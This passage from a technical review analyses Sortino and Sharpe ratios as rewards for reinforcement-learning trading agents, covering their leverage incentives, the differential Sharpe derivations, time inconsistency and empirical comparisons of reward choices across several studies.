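How much difference this makes depends on the distribution of returns. *Downside Loss Aversion and Portfolio Management* compares portfolios chosen by variance with portfolios chosen by downside risk. They hardly differ when returns are close to normal, but differ significantly when large losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. Cesarone and colleagues tested seventeen strategies on the current members of the Dow Jones (over 18.6 years) and the Nasdaq-100 (over 14.1 years), and found that replacing volatility with its downside counterpart made no significant difference to the Sharpe ratio. They tested only portfolios of large companies' shares without short selling, so the result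 is weak evidence about options or other bets with lopsided returns.

### The coin-toss bet under three targets

In the coin-toss game, a stake of f returns +0.5f on heads and −0.4f on tails, and the safe rate is zero. Assume the agent can also borrow at that rate, so f can exceed 1. Assume too that training works perfectly, so the agent maximises the ratio itself rather than a per-step approximation.

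The average return is 0.05f. If tails falls short of the target T and heads doesn't, the shortfall is 0.4f + T on half the tosses. The downside deviation is then (0.4f + T)/√2, and the ratio is

S(f) = √2 × (0.05f − T) / (0.4f + T)

Its slope as the stake grows is

S′(f) = √2 × 0.45T / (0.4f + T)²

Everything in the slope is positive except possibly T, so the sign of the target decides whether a larger stake helps.

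With a target of 0, the stake cancels out and the Sortino ratio is √2 × 0.05/0.4, or 0.177, however much the agent bets. Staking 1% of wealth scores the same as staking all of it, so the agent's final stake would depend on its starting point or on noise in training. The Sharpe ratio has the same problem, since it is 0.111 for every stake.

With a target of 1%, the ratio rises with every increase in the stake, from 0.032 at the Kelly fraction of 0.25 to 0.138 at f = 1 and 0.157 at f = 2. At f = 2, the agent borrows as much as it owns so that it can stake twice its wealth. Heads then doubles its wealth and tails leaves it with a fifth. After one heads and one tails it has 40% of what it started with, so median wealth shrinks by about 37% a toss. At f = 2.5 the ratio is higher still, at 0.161, even though a single tails wipes out the account.

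With a target of −1%, the formula applies only to stakes above 0.025. At or below that stake, tails costs no more than 1% of wealth, so the return never falls below the target and the downside deviation is zero. Since the average return is above the target, the ratio is infinite for every stake from 0 to 0.025, and an agent that maximizes it barely trades. Even a stake of 0.025 raises median wealth by only 13% over 100 tosses, compared with 86% at the Kelly fraction. If a programmer adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, the agent will stake about 0.025.

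| Stake f | Ratio, target −1% | Ratio, target 0 | Ratio, target 1% | Median change in wealth per toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | infinite | 0.177 | −0.619 | +0.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.032 | +0.6% |
| 1 | 0.218 | 0.177 | 0.138 | −5.1% |
| 2 | 0.197 | 0.177 | 0.157 | −36.8% |

In *Sortino(γ)*, Kroll, Marchioni and Ben-Horin (2024) prove the general rule for any mix of a safe asset and a risky one whose average return is above the target. As the share in the risky asset grows, the Sortino ratio rises if the target is above the safe rate, falls if the target is below it, and stays the same if the two are equal.

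Dividing the ratio's numerator and denominator by the stake shows why. With a safe rate of zero, staking f against a target T gives the same ratio as staking everything against a target of T/f. A larger stake therefore moves the effective target closer to the safe rate, which makes a 1% target easier to reach and a −1% target harder. All three columns in the table approach 0.177 as the stake grows.

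Kroll and colleagues illustrate the rule with simulations based on ten years of monthly S&P 500 returns. The ratio was most sensitive to the mix of shares and cash when a small part of the portfolio was in shares. They warn that a fund manager can raise the ratio just by shifting money between the two, without picking better shares.

This is a problem for Sortino's original purpose. A pension fund that needs 8% a year when cash pays 4% has a reason to take some risk, since cash is certain to miss the goal. The ratio reflects that reason but sets no limit on borrowing. The opposite problem can arise by accident. If a designer keeps the common target of zero and then adds interest on cash to the simulation, the target falls below the safe rate, and an agent that holds only cash has an infinite ratio.

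### Log returns and targets out of reach

*Optimal allocation using the Sortino ratio* (Nassar and Ephrem, 2020) applies the ratio to log growth instead of simple returns to choose a gambler's stake. The bets are even-money, and shortfalls are measured in average growth over a whole run of bets. With 90 bets and a target of 2%, the best stake rises with the probability of winning, but the ratio exceeds 2 only when that probability is above 83.55%.

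Switching to log returns also removes the incentive to borrow in the coin-toss game. Raising the stake above the Kelly fraction of 0.25 lowers average log growth and deepens the loss on tails, so the ratio's numerator falls and its denominator rises. As long as some stake can beat the target, the best stake is therefore at most 0.25. Its exact value depends on the target. With shortfalls measured toss by toss, the best stake is about 0.10 for a target of 0.1% growth and about 0.225 for a target of 0.5%. With a target of zero, the ratio keeps improving as the stake shrinks towards zero.

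Nassar and Ephrem also tested their method on the Dow Jones index from 1985 to 2019, using simulated signals that correctly predicted the next day's direction 60% of the time. The strategy averaged 24.74% a year with a Sortino ratio of 2.29, before trading costs. Because they assumed this accuracy, the result shows how the staking rule performs when a trader has a real advantage, but not whether a trader could find one.

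The target for this test is 3%. If that means growth per bet, as in the formula used, it is unreachable, because the highest expected log growth from an even-money bet won 60% of the time is about 2.0%. With an unreachable target, the ratio favours more risk for the same average return. For example, if two funds both average 1 percentage point below the target and have downside deviations of 2% and 10%, their ratios are −0.5 and −0.1. An agent maximising the ratio would choose the second fund, because dividing the same shortfall by a larger deviation gives a ratio closer to zero.

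### When the problem has no solution

An optimisation problem is ill-posed if it has no best answer, for instance because the score can grow without limit. *Behavioral Portfolio Selection in Continuous Time* (2007) treats an ill-posed portfolio problem as a sign that the model's trade-off is set wrongly.

Cesarone and colleagues give a condition that rules this out for the Sortino ratio when the investor cannot borrow or sell short. Every available portfolio must have some chance of falling below the target. The condition fails if any asset never returns less than the target. Cash is such an asset in the coin-toss game when the target is −1% or 0. The condition also fails if the target is the return of a market index and the investor can hold the index, because that holding never falls below the target.

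When the condition holds and at least one portfolio has an average return above the target, the Sortino ratio is easy to maximise. Doubling every portfolio weight, including cash, doubles both the average excess over the target and the downside deviation, so the ratio stays the same. An optimiser can therefore fix the excess at 1, find the weights with the smallest downside deviation, and rescale them to add up to 100%. This search is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

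Even when the optimization problem has a solution, that solution can be a bad policy. In the coin-toss game without borrowing, only the 1% target meets the condition, and its solution is to stake everything on every toss, the same ruinous policy that a profit reward produces.

The condition covers all possible returns, including any missing from the record an agent learns from. Kidd retells an example from Sortino and Forsey about the Japanese stock market, which rose every year from 1980 to 1989. An analyst using those annual returns and a target of zero would have found no downside deviation and an infinite ratio. In 1990 the market fell 39%. The monthly record included 36 losing months, but the worst return was only −12%. Sortino and Forsey randomly recombined the monthly returns into simulated years, a method called bootstrapping, and found a remote chance of losing 42.7% in a single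 year. Bootstrapping only reuses returns already in the record, so it would not reveal the risk of a strategy such as option selling if its rare large loss had yet to occur.

Small samples cause the same trouble in optimisation. *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures* examines investors who minimise the worst loss in their data. If a combination of assets made money in every recorded period, scaling it up improves the score indefinitely, so no solution exists. The chance that a solution exists depends on the number of assets relative to the number of periods. Short training episodes create a similar risk for an agent. In the coin-toss game, about 3% of five-toss episodes contain no tails, and in those episodes every positive stake has an infinite Sortino ratio at a target of zero.

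### Repairs

The simplest fix is to limit leverage. This keeps the stake finite, but with a 1% target the agent takes as much leverage as the limit allows, so whoever sets the limit in effect chooses the stake.

Kroll and colleagues instead let the target vary with the portfolio, setting it to the safe rate plus a fixed fraction c of the portfolio's expected return above the safe rate. (They call this fraction γ, but it is not a discount factor.) The ratio then no longer depends on the mix of safe and risky assets. When c is 0.5, every stake in the coin-toss game has a ratio of 0.083.

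This version is useful for choosing what to hold. In an example from Kroll and colleagues, asset X returns between 0% and 20%, asset Y returns between 5% and 10%, every value in each range is equally likely, and cash pays 7.2%. Neither asset alone is clearly better. But putting 30% in X and the rest in cash returns between 5.04% and 11.04%, which beats Y at every percentile. Kroll and colleagues prove that when such a mix exists, their ratio never ranks Y above X. The ratio doesn't determine how much to put in X, so an agent that must also decide the amount needs another rule.

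An investor can avoid the ratio by fixing the average return and minimising downside risk. Cesarone and colleagues show that this problem is convex, and *Robust enhanced index tracking portfolio selection under distributional uncertainty* (2026) proves that a version for investors who are unsure of the return distribution has a unique solution. With many assets, the method finds the least risky way to earn the required return. With a single risky bet, the required return determines the stake. If the bet returns an average of 0.05 per unit staked, requiring an average of 1.25% per toss means staking 0.25, since 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125.

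The remaining repair replaces division with subtraction. The textbook chapter *Downside risk portfolios* weighs expected return against a downside-risk term. In the notation of the mean-variance score, the objective becomes the average return minus κ/2 times the squared downside deviation. For the coin-toss game with a target of zero, that is

0.05f − (κ/2) × 0.08f²

which is highest at f = 0.625/κ. An investor with κ = 2.5 stakes 0.25, and one with κ = 5 stakes half as much. The target now matters much less. With κ = 2.5, the best stake is 0.225 for a target of 1% and 0.275 for a target of −1%, so a more demanding target makes the agent slightly more careful.

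The downside deviation has to be squared because, when the target is zero, average return and plain downside deviation both grow in proportion to the stake. If the objective subtracted a multiple of the plain deviation, the agent would bet nothing when the multiple was above 0.177 and as much as it could borrow when the multiple was below that. Squaring makes the penalty grow faster than the return, so beyond some stake, betting more lowers the objective. The squared version also splits exactly into rewards for individual steps, since each period's return and shortfall depend on that period alone. The investor still has to choose κ, and the objective does not penalize risk above the target.

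### The order of returns

Shuffling a series of returns changes neither its average nor its downside deviation, so the Sortino ratio stays the same. Drawdown, the fall in wealth from its highest point so far, does depend on the order. An agent that stakes 0.25 and sees ten heads and ten tails ends with a gain of about 13% and a Sortino ratio of 0.177 at a target of zero, whatever the order. Its wealth never falls more than 10% below its peak if heads and tails alternate, starting with heads, but it falls 65% below its peak if all ten heads come first.

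The difference matters to anyone who needs the money midway, like the couple saving for a house deposit. Gao and colleagues also report the Calmar ratio, which divides the average return by the largest drawdown. Like the Sortino ratio, the penalty on squared shortfalls scores each period without regard to the losses that came before it.

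## Turning a ratio into a reward for each step

A penalty on squared shortfalls splits into one reward per period, but the Sharpe and Sortino ratios don't, because the effect of one return on a ratio depends on all the others. For example, if two funds both average 1% a month, with standard deviations of 2% and 0.2%, a 5% month raises the first fund's Sharpe ratio but lowers the second's.

An agent rewarded only at the end of the year, with the year's ratio, can't learn while it trades, and it has just one number from which to learn which of about 250 daily decisions helped. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) rejects the plain Sharpe ratio because the agent couldn't learn from it during trading. It instead uses a differential reward, which is the marginal effect of the latest return on a running version of the ratio. John Moody and Lizhong Wu derived the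 first such reward in the late 1990s, and Moody and Saffell presented it in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998) as a way for an agent to learn after every trade.

### Deriving the differential Sharpe ratio

Let r be the latest return, A the running average of returns and B the running average of squared returns. Each new return updates both averages:

new A = A + η(r − A)

new B = B + η(r² − B)

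The adaptation rate η sets how quickly old returns fade. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* sets it to about 1/252, for the 252 trading days in a year, so a return from a year ago counts about 37% as much as today's. The running variance is B − A², and with a safe rate of zero the running Sharpe ratio is

S = A / √(B − A²)

If η were zero, the new return would leave S unchanged. For a small η, the change in S is roughly η times the slope of S with respect to η, measured at η = 0. That slope has two parts. Raising A changes S at a rate of B/(B − A²)^(3/2), and raising B changes it at a rate of −½A/(B − A²)^(3/2). Per unit of η, A moves by r − A and B by r² − B. Multiplying each movement by its rate and adding the two gives the differential Sharpe ratio:

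D = [B(r − A) − ½A(r² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

The new running ratio is approximately S + ηD. The first term of D rewards a return above the running average. When A is positive, the second term of D penalises a return whose square is above the running average of squares. The program needs to store only A and B, however long the agent has been trading.

### The penalty on large gains

The slope of D with respect to the latest return is (B − Ar)/(B − A²)^(3/2). When A is positive, the reward peaks at a return of B/A, and any gain above that level receives a smaller reward. In *Knowledge Discovery for Time Series*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Moody, Saffell (2005) points out that this conflicts with what most investors mean by risk.

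The peak lies 1/S standard deviations above the average return, so its importance depends on the length of a step. A daily Sharpe ratio of 0.1 and a monthly one of 0.5 correspond to similar annual ratios, roughly 1.6 and 1.7. But the penalty starts ten standard deviations above the average return for the daily trader and only two above it for the monthly trader.

### Removing the penalty

Saffell wanted a reward that reflected investors' dislike of drawdowns. Fund managers often use the Sterling ratio, which divides the annualised return by the largest drawdown. Saffell found drawdowns awkward to minimise, so he used downside deviation instead. The resulting downside deviation ratio is the Sortino ratio with a target of zero.

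Let d be the running downside deviation. Its square follows the same kind of update, with gains counted as zero:

new d² = d² + η(min(r, 0)² − d²)

The running ratio is A/d. Raising A changes it at a rate of 1/d, and raising d² changes it at a rate of −A/(2d³). Multiplying by the movements in A and d², adding and simplifying gives the differential downside deviation ratio:

D = (r − A/2)/d − A × min(r, 0)²/(2d³)

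The last term is zero for a gain, so the reward rises linearly with r. For a loss, the term adds a penalty that grows with the square of the loss.

Suppose the running average return A is 1% and, in squared percentage points, B is 5. The variance is then 4, the standard deviation 2% and the Sharpe ratio 0.5. Let the downside deviation d be 1%, which makes the downside ratio 1. If the next return is 10%, the two rewards are

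Sharpe: [5 × 9 − ½ × 95] / 8 = −0.31

Downside: (10 − 0.5) / 1 = 9.5

With η = 0.01, the same return lowers the running Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.4995 and raises the downside ratio from 1 to 1.095. The table gives the rewards for other returns from the same starting point.

| Latest return | Differential Sharpe ratio | Differential downside deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −3% | −2.75 | −8.0 |
| 0% | −0.31 | −0.5 |
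| 3% | 1.00 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 4.5 |
| 10% | −0.31 | 9.5 |

The Sharpe reward peaks at 5%, and a 10% gain earns no more than a return of zero.

Both rewards can be positive for a large loss when the running average is negative, as it often is early in training. If A is −1% and B is still 5, the Sharpe reward for a 10% loss is +0.31, and the downside reward is +1.5 if the downside deviation is 2%. This happens because the ratio is negative, so a larger denominator moves it closer to zero, as with a Sortino target that is out of reach.

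### Saffell's experiments

Saffell trained agents with recurrent reinforcement learning, a method Moody and Wu had proposed. This method adjusts the policy directly to raise the latest differential reward, without estimating the value of future rewards. The policy takes the agent's previous position as an input because changing position costs money. In each period the agent could hold a long position (which profits if the price rises), a short position (which profits if it falls) or no position. Long and short positions were always the same size.

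An early test used artificial prices with short-lived trends and a lot of noise. Agents rewarded with the differential Sharpe ratio trained on 1,000 periods, then traded and kept learning over 9,000 more. All 100 runs ended with a positive Sharpe ratio, and the agents traded less as trading costs rose from 0.2% to 1%. Because the trends were exploitable, the test shows that an agent can learn to find an existing pattern with this reward.

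To compare the two ratios, Saffell generated ten artificial price series with skewed returns and trained 100 agents on each ratio, using ten random starting points per series. On average, each group scored better than the other on the ratio it was trained on. The worst drawdowns among the downside-trained agents were about half as large as the worst among the Sharpe-trained ones. In one stretch of trading, the downside-trained agent stayed out of the market during most of the other agent's worst losses. The standard deviation kept rising while the Sharpe-trained agent was recovering, so the Sharpe ratio penalised the recovery.

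The reduction in drawdowns is encouraging because neither reward measures them. But the evidence comes from the extremes of only ten price series, and the thesis describes the returns as negatively skewed in one chart and positively skewed in another. The direction of the skew matters because the Sharpe ratio's penalty on large gains should do the most harm when returns have a long upper tail.

Saffell also trained an agent on the downside ratio to trade pounds against dollars, using half-hourly quotes from the first eight months of 1996. The agent trained on about two months of data and traded for the next two weeks. Saffell then moved the training window forward and repeated this. Over about six months of simulated trading, the agent made an annualised 15% with a Sharpe ratio of 2.3. It traded about once every five hours and paid the gap between buying and selling quotes on each trade.

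Saffell warns against expecting the same results from live trading. The quotes were indicative, so the agent might not have been able to trade at those prices. It may have exploited small-scale price patterns that nobody could trade on in real time. The simulation also assumed that pounds were equally easy to trade at every hour of the working week, but trading at quiet times would have cost more. No Sharpe-trained agent was tested on the same data, so the result doesn't show what the downside reward contributed.

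A longer test compared two learning methods, using agents that switched between US shares and Treasury bills each month from 1970 to 1994. Each strategy followed the majority vote of a group of agents. Recurrent reinforcement learning made a total profit of 5,860%, compared with 3,359% for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and 1,348% for holding shares throughout. Recurrent reinforcement learning needed 17 adjustable parameters, while Q-learning needed 1,052. Saffell argues that the value of every possible trade can be much harder to represent than a rule for choosing one, which is a reason to want a reward that is informative at every step.

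### Denominators near zero

Both differential rewards divide by a power of a risk estimate, which can be very small. Before the first trade there is no estimate, and an agent that has not yet had a losing period has a downside deviation of zero. In the earlier example, a 3% loss earned a downside reward of −8. If d had been 0.1% instead of 1%, the same loss would have earned −4,535, enough to outweigh everything else in a batch of training data. The linear approximation is also inaccurate here. With η = 0.01, it predicts that the running ratio will fall by 45, but the ratio only falls from 10 to 3.

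*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), which trains agents to trade Nasdaq-100 shares, sets a minimum value for the variance to keep the division from producing extreme values. Whenever that minimum applies, the agent is no longer maximising the Sharpe ratio. The paper also subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of any increase in drawdown.

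The paper's formula has a less obvious flaw. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a return exceeds the average, and S is the Sharpe ratio so far, the differential Sharpe ratio is z − ½S(z² − 1). The paper uses z − ½Sz², which leaves out ½S. This makes little difference to which return scores best at any single step, since ½S depends only on earlier returns. But over many steps, an agent with a steady record has an average z of about 0 and an average z² of about 1, so its average reward is about zero under the full formula and about −½S under the shortened one. The shortened formula therefore gives less reward to whichever of two steady agents has the better Sharpe ratio.

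### Running averages missing from the state

The reward for a return depends on A and B, so the same return can earn different rewards, and the difference is noise to an agent that can't observe A and B. In the example, a 10% gain earned −0.31, but it would have earned +1.74 if the standard deviation had been 4% instead of 2%.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-step game in which ignoring history also leads to the wrong action. The score is the lower of two payoffs. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with 90% probability and −2 otherwise. After a first payoff of 1, the gamble is better because the certain 0 always lowers the score. After −1, the certain 0 is better because it can't lower the score.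 A policy that remembers the first payoff averages −0.15. An earlier method that ignores it always chooses the certain 0 and averages −0.5.

### Rewards that don't add up to the ratio

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* argues that an agent maximising its future differential Sharpe rewards learns to maximise risk-adjusted return. This is only approximately true. The sum of the rewards, multiplied by η, approximates the change in a running Sharpe ratio that gives recent returns more weight, and the errors accumulate. In the example, the reward for the 10% gain implied a running Sharpe ratio of 0.4969, but the actual ratio was 0.4995.

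In the coin-toss game, this reward doesn't determine how much the agent should stake. If the agent has staked a quarter of its wealth for a long time, A has settled at 1.25% and the standard deviation at 11.25%. Heads then earns a reward of +1 and tails −1, for an average of zero. The same is true of any other constant stake. If the agent now doubles its stake or stakes nothing for one toss, its average reward falls to −0.056. An agent that maximises its immediate reward therefore keeps whatever stake it has been using, and so does one trained on the downside version. Saffell's agents avoided this problem because their positions had a fixed size.

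Nägele and colleagues avoid the approximation by setting each reward to the exact change in the Sharpe ratio of all returns so far. As with log returns, the intermediate values cancel, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the final ratio. They add the average return, the average squared return and the number of returns to the agent's state. A single return has a standard deviation of zero, so the designer still has to choose the first reward.

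They tested this on a portfolio split among 11 sectors of the S&P 500, training on five years of data at a time. The agent trained with the exact reward had a Sharpe ratio of 13.33 on the training years, compared with 10.51 for the agent trained with the differential one. In later test years the two were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.53. Both agents had overfitted badly, so the more accurate reward mostly helped the agent fit the training data.

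### Plans that look wrong once under way

Even an exact ratio can lead to a plan that the investor would want to abandon halfway through, a problem economists call time inconsistency. It affects any objective that includes the variance of final wealth and is easiest to see in the mean-variance score.

Suppose an investor with 100 faces two tosses of the coin and sets κ, the score's weight on risk, to 0.01. The plan with the highest score stakes 25.0 on the first toss, then 21.9 after heads or 27.4 after tails. Staking more after a loss narrows the gap between expected final wealth after heads and after tails, which reduces the variance measured from the start. Once the first result is known, this gap no longer adds to the variance, so an investor who recalculates then would stake 24.7 in either case.

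Expected utility doesn't have this problem, because the expected utility of a plan is the average of its expected utilities after heads and after tails, so improving what happens after heads always improves the whole plan. The overall variance includes the spread between the branch averages as well as the average variance within the branches. *Time Consistent Behavior Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (2014) identifies this property of variance as the cause of the inconsistency.

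One response is precommitment, where the investor chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it. *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation* (2019) mentions that a covenant set by creditors could enforce this. Another, proposed by the economists Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri in 2010, is to treat the problem as a game between the investor and their later selves. At each date, the investor picks the best action given what the later selves will do. *Time-Consistent Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2012) explains that the solution is found by working backwards from the end, so the investor never has a reason to deviate from it. In the two-toss example, this gives a stake of 24.7 each time. Ritter's per-step reward, which penalises the variance of each change in wealth separately, gives the same stakes.

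*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) shows that the game's time-consistent solution scores worse on the original objective than the precommitted plan, and that the gap grows with the horizon. With two tosses, the precommitted plan scores 101.24 and the game's solution scores 101.23. With 100 tosses and unlimited borrowing, the scores are about 221 and 162. *Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (2023) finds that time-consistent strategies tend to be more cautious over long horizons.

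The precommitted plan gets its higher score by betting more after losses, which many investors would regard as a fault in a fund manager, so the score alone doesn't show which plan an investor should want. A designer who trains an agent on the whole-episode score and then freezes the policy is choosing precommitment, perhaps unintentionally. Retraining the agent halfway through, with the score restarted from that date, can change the plan.

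### Optimising the Sharpe ratio without changing the rewards

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the per-step rewards and changes how the learning algorithm combines them. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates the value of a state as the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This works because a discounted sum can be built up one reward at a time. The quantities that a Sharpe ratio depends on can also be updated one reward at a time, even though the ratio itself can't be updated from its old value alone.

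For each state, the algorithm estimates a small set of statistics about the returns still to come, such as their number, their sum and the sum of their squares. Adding an earlier return r increases the first by 1, the second by r and the third by r². A final step uses the three to calculate the average and standard deviation, then divides the average by the standard deviation. For example, if the remaining returns are 1% and 2%, the count is 2, the sum is 3, the sum of squares is 5 and the Sharpe ratio is 3. Adding a 6% return before them changes the statistics to 3, 9 and 41 and lowers the ratio to 1.39. The calculation is exact, so it preserves the Sharpe ratio's penalty on large gains.

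The statistics describe only future returns, so the agent's state doesn't need to include running averages of past returns. Each decision is judged by the Sharpe ratio of the returns that follow it, given how the policy will act later. This is closer to Basak and Chabakauri's game than to a plan fixed at the start.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on the same 11 sectors, with ten overlapping training periods and five random seeds. The table gives the average Sharpe ratio over test years from 2012 to 2021, with its standard deviation across seeds.

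| Method | Sharpe ratio in test years |
|---|---|
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| Exact changes in the ratio (Nägele and colleagues) | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

The new method was the best or close to it in eight of the ten years, but the spread across seeds is nearly as large as its average score, and all ten years come from one market. The differential reward scored 0.29 in this experiment but 0.53 in Nägele and colleagues' version, so training details also affect the results considerably.

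"Exact" also needs qualifying when outcomes are random. Tang and colleagues note that, with the learning algorithm in this test, their method in effect maximises the aggregate of expected rewards instead of the expected aggregate. These can differ: if two coin flips each pay 0 or 1, the expected value of the larger payoff is 0.75, but the larger of the two expected payoffs is 0.5. For an investor who wants the expected aggregate, they suggest learning the whole distribution of outcomes.

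A poor method of combining rewards can cause the same problems as poorly chosen rewards. Tang and colleagues trained an agent to maximize the sum of its rewards minus their variance in a simulated moon landing. A good landing brings a large reward and a crash brings a large penalty. Either would raise the variance, so the agent avoided both by hovering until the episode ended.

Tang and colleagues say their method doesn't directly support semivariance, because a program can't compute it in a single pass with a fixed amount of memory. That is true when shortfalls are measured from the average, which changes with every new return. With a fixed target, each squared shortfall is known as soon as the return arrives, so a running sum is enough. The same recursion could therefore handle the Sortino ratio, but the reward would keep the ratio's incentive to borrow when the target is above the safe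 rate.

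## Experiments that change only the reward

A researcher can test whether a reward improves the measure it is based on by training one algorithm on the same prices with several rewards, then scoring every agent on the same measures over a later period. Few studies change only the reward, and their results often disagree.

### Five rewards for one currency trader

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, Bertašius (2025) trained a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) to trade euros against dollars at 15-minute intervals. The price data ran from January 2022 to May 2025, with the first 70% used for training and the rest, about a year, for evaluation. Bertašius trained the network five times with each reward, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and random choices.

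The table shows the average results for one reward of each kind. The Sortino reward uses the last 100 returns. The weighted reward is profit minus penalties for risk, trading costs and drawdown. The self-reward is the larger of a hand-made score and a second network's prediction of that score. The imitation reward is the agent's profit minus the profit of a trader who follows the trend with hindsight. Drawdowns are in currency units, and the account starts with 10,000.

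| Reward | Return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (change in equity) | 9.27% | 1.14 | 765 | 186 |
| Sortino ratio | 2.17% | 0.30 | 1,001 | 273 |
| Weighted | 6.58% | 0.96 | 396 | 959 |
| Self-reward | 6.26% | 0.77 | 862 | 353 |
| Imitation | −3.07% | −0.34 | 1,151 | 53 |

The agent trained on profit had a higher return, a higher Sharpe ratio and a smaller drawdown than the one trained on the Sortino ratio. Bertašius didn't report the Sortino ratio for any agent, so the experiment can't show whether training on that ratio improved it.

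The weighted reward roughly halved the drawdown, but the agent trained on it traded five times as often as the profit-trained agent. It gained 0.007% of the account per trade, compared with 0.05% for the profit-trained agent, so a small extra cost per trade would erase its gain. The thesis is inconsistent about costs. It describes a simulator that charges commission and the gap between buying and selling prices, then lists transaction costs among the things it left out.

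A more serious problem is how Bertašius chose the models. Each run saved a version of the agent after each of 50 passes through the training data. Bertašius tested all 50 versions on the evaluation data and reported the best one, which biases the results in the table upward. Averaging over five seeds doesn't remove this bias, because each seed's result is already the best of 50.

The bias also favours rewards that give erratic results. Suppose no version has any skill, and returns vary between versions with a standard deviation of 4% under one reward and 1% under another. If the versions were independent, the best of 50 would return about 9% on average under the first reward and 2.2% under the second. These spreads are invented, and the real bias is probably smaller because successive versions of an agent resemble each other. But Bertašius found that profit rewards gave noisier results from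 one pass to the next than risk-adjusted ones. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* avoids the problem by choosing its model on separate validation data.

The evaluation period is also short. A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1 from market luck alone, which is larger than the gap between 1.14 and 0.30. The spread across seeds doesn't include this luck, because all the agents traded through the same year.

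Bertašius also trained agents on log returns and percentage returns, and they learned less smoothly early in training than agents trained on profit. As long as the account stays near 10,000, a log return is roughly the profit divided by 10,000, so almost the same policy should be optimal for each of these rewards. The difference in learning may come from scale, because Bertašius used the same learning rate and exploration settings for rewards that differed in size by a factor of 10,000.

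### Tests on US shares

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment*, Liu and Yang (2025) used a much longer test period, from January 2000 to December 2020. Their agent set monthly weights for the 200 largest US companies, with long and short positions. It observed a few factors that a neural network had extracted from share returns and 94 company characteristics. Liu and Yang compared three rewards: log returns, the differential Sharpe ratio and the differential downside deviation ratio. They used two training algorithms, PPO and DDPG.

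With PPO, the log-return agent had a Sharpe ratio of 0.94, the downside-trained agent 0.85 and the agent trained on the differential Sharpe ratio 0.41. With DDPG, the downside-trained agent had the highest Sharpe ratio at 0.62, followed by the log-return agent at 0.42 and the Sharpe-trained agent at 0.03. For each algorithm, the agents ranked in the same order on total return and the Sterling ratio. The DDPG results contradict Liu and Yang's conclusion that log returns consistently produce the best agent.

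They argue that log returns succeed because the factors the agent observes are also a kind of return, so a network can easily connect them to the reward. That would fit the PPO results, but DDPG used the same factors. Changing the algorithm also mattered about as much as changing the reward. The log-return agent's Sharpe ratio fell by more than half when DDPG replaced PPO.

Over 21 years, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.22. The gap of 0.09 between the top two PPO agents therefore means little, but the poor result for the differential Sharpe reward is harder to dismiss. Liu and Yang averaged the portfolios from five seeds into one, so their results don't show how much the individual agents varied. The returns were also modest, since by the paper's formula the best agent's 24.58% is its total over the whole period, or about 1% a year.

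*Less is more*, a master's thesis by Steinmeister (2019), compared similar rewards, with 30 agents for each. Every month, the agents chose a long or short position in the S&P 500 and kept the rest of their money in Treasury bills. Trading cost 0.5%. The data covered 240 months for training, 200 for validation and 330 for testing.

The agents trained on plain returns did best on average in the test and had smaller drawdowns. All 30 of them had settled on similar policies by the validation period. The downside-trained agents split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one. The correlation between their final wealth in validation and in the test was 0.92, so an investor could have picked the successful ones before the test. Steinmeister suggests that noisy risk estimates may have made the risk-adjusted rewards confusing, and that a simpler objective carries less risk of overfitting when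 data is limited.

The comparison changed more than the reward, however. The Sharpe-trained agents went through the training data 100 times and the others 500 times. The running averages in the Sharpe reward had a memory of about a year, while those in the downside reward had a memory of about 83 years, longer than the period the data covered.

The printed formula for the downside reward also mistakenly divides gains by the cube of the downside deviation instead of by the deviation itself. With a monthly downside deviation of 3%, a gain would count roughly a thousand times as much as an equal loss. If Steinmeister's program used this formula, the agents trained on the downside reward had almost no reason to avoid losses.

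### Twenty agents in three kinds of market

Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025), researchers at the insurer AXA and the Swiss university EPFL, made a stronger comparison in *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*. Their agents divided money between shares, government bonds and a fund with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. The test periods were a rising market before the pandemic, the pandemic itself and a later downturn. For each period, the researchers trained 20 agents and chose models on separate validation data.

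One reward was the differential Sharpe ratio. Another turned negative when the drawdown exceeded the 60/40 fund's. The researchers' own "regret" reward compared the agent's allocation with the one that had the best Sharpe ratio in hindsight. Each cell in the table lists the results for the three test periods in order.

| Reward | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
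| Differential Sharpe | 5.3%, 9.3%, −2.4% | 0.87, 0.88, −0.18 | 10.4%, 17.8%, 21.5% |
| Drawdown | 4.1%, 7.2%, −3.8% | 0.92, 0.83, −0.37 | 7.3%, 13.4%, 22.4% |
| Regret | 6.4%, 12.8%, −0.7% | 0.86, 0.84, −0.005 | 10.8%, 26.6%, 20.5% |

Each reward produced the best Sharpe ratio in one of the three periods, so training on the Sharpe ratio gave no visible advantage. The drawdown reward worked better. Its agents had the smallest drawdown in two of the three periods, but they also earned the least.

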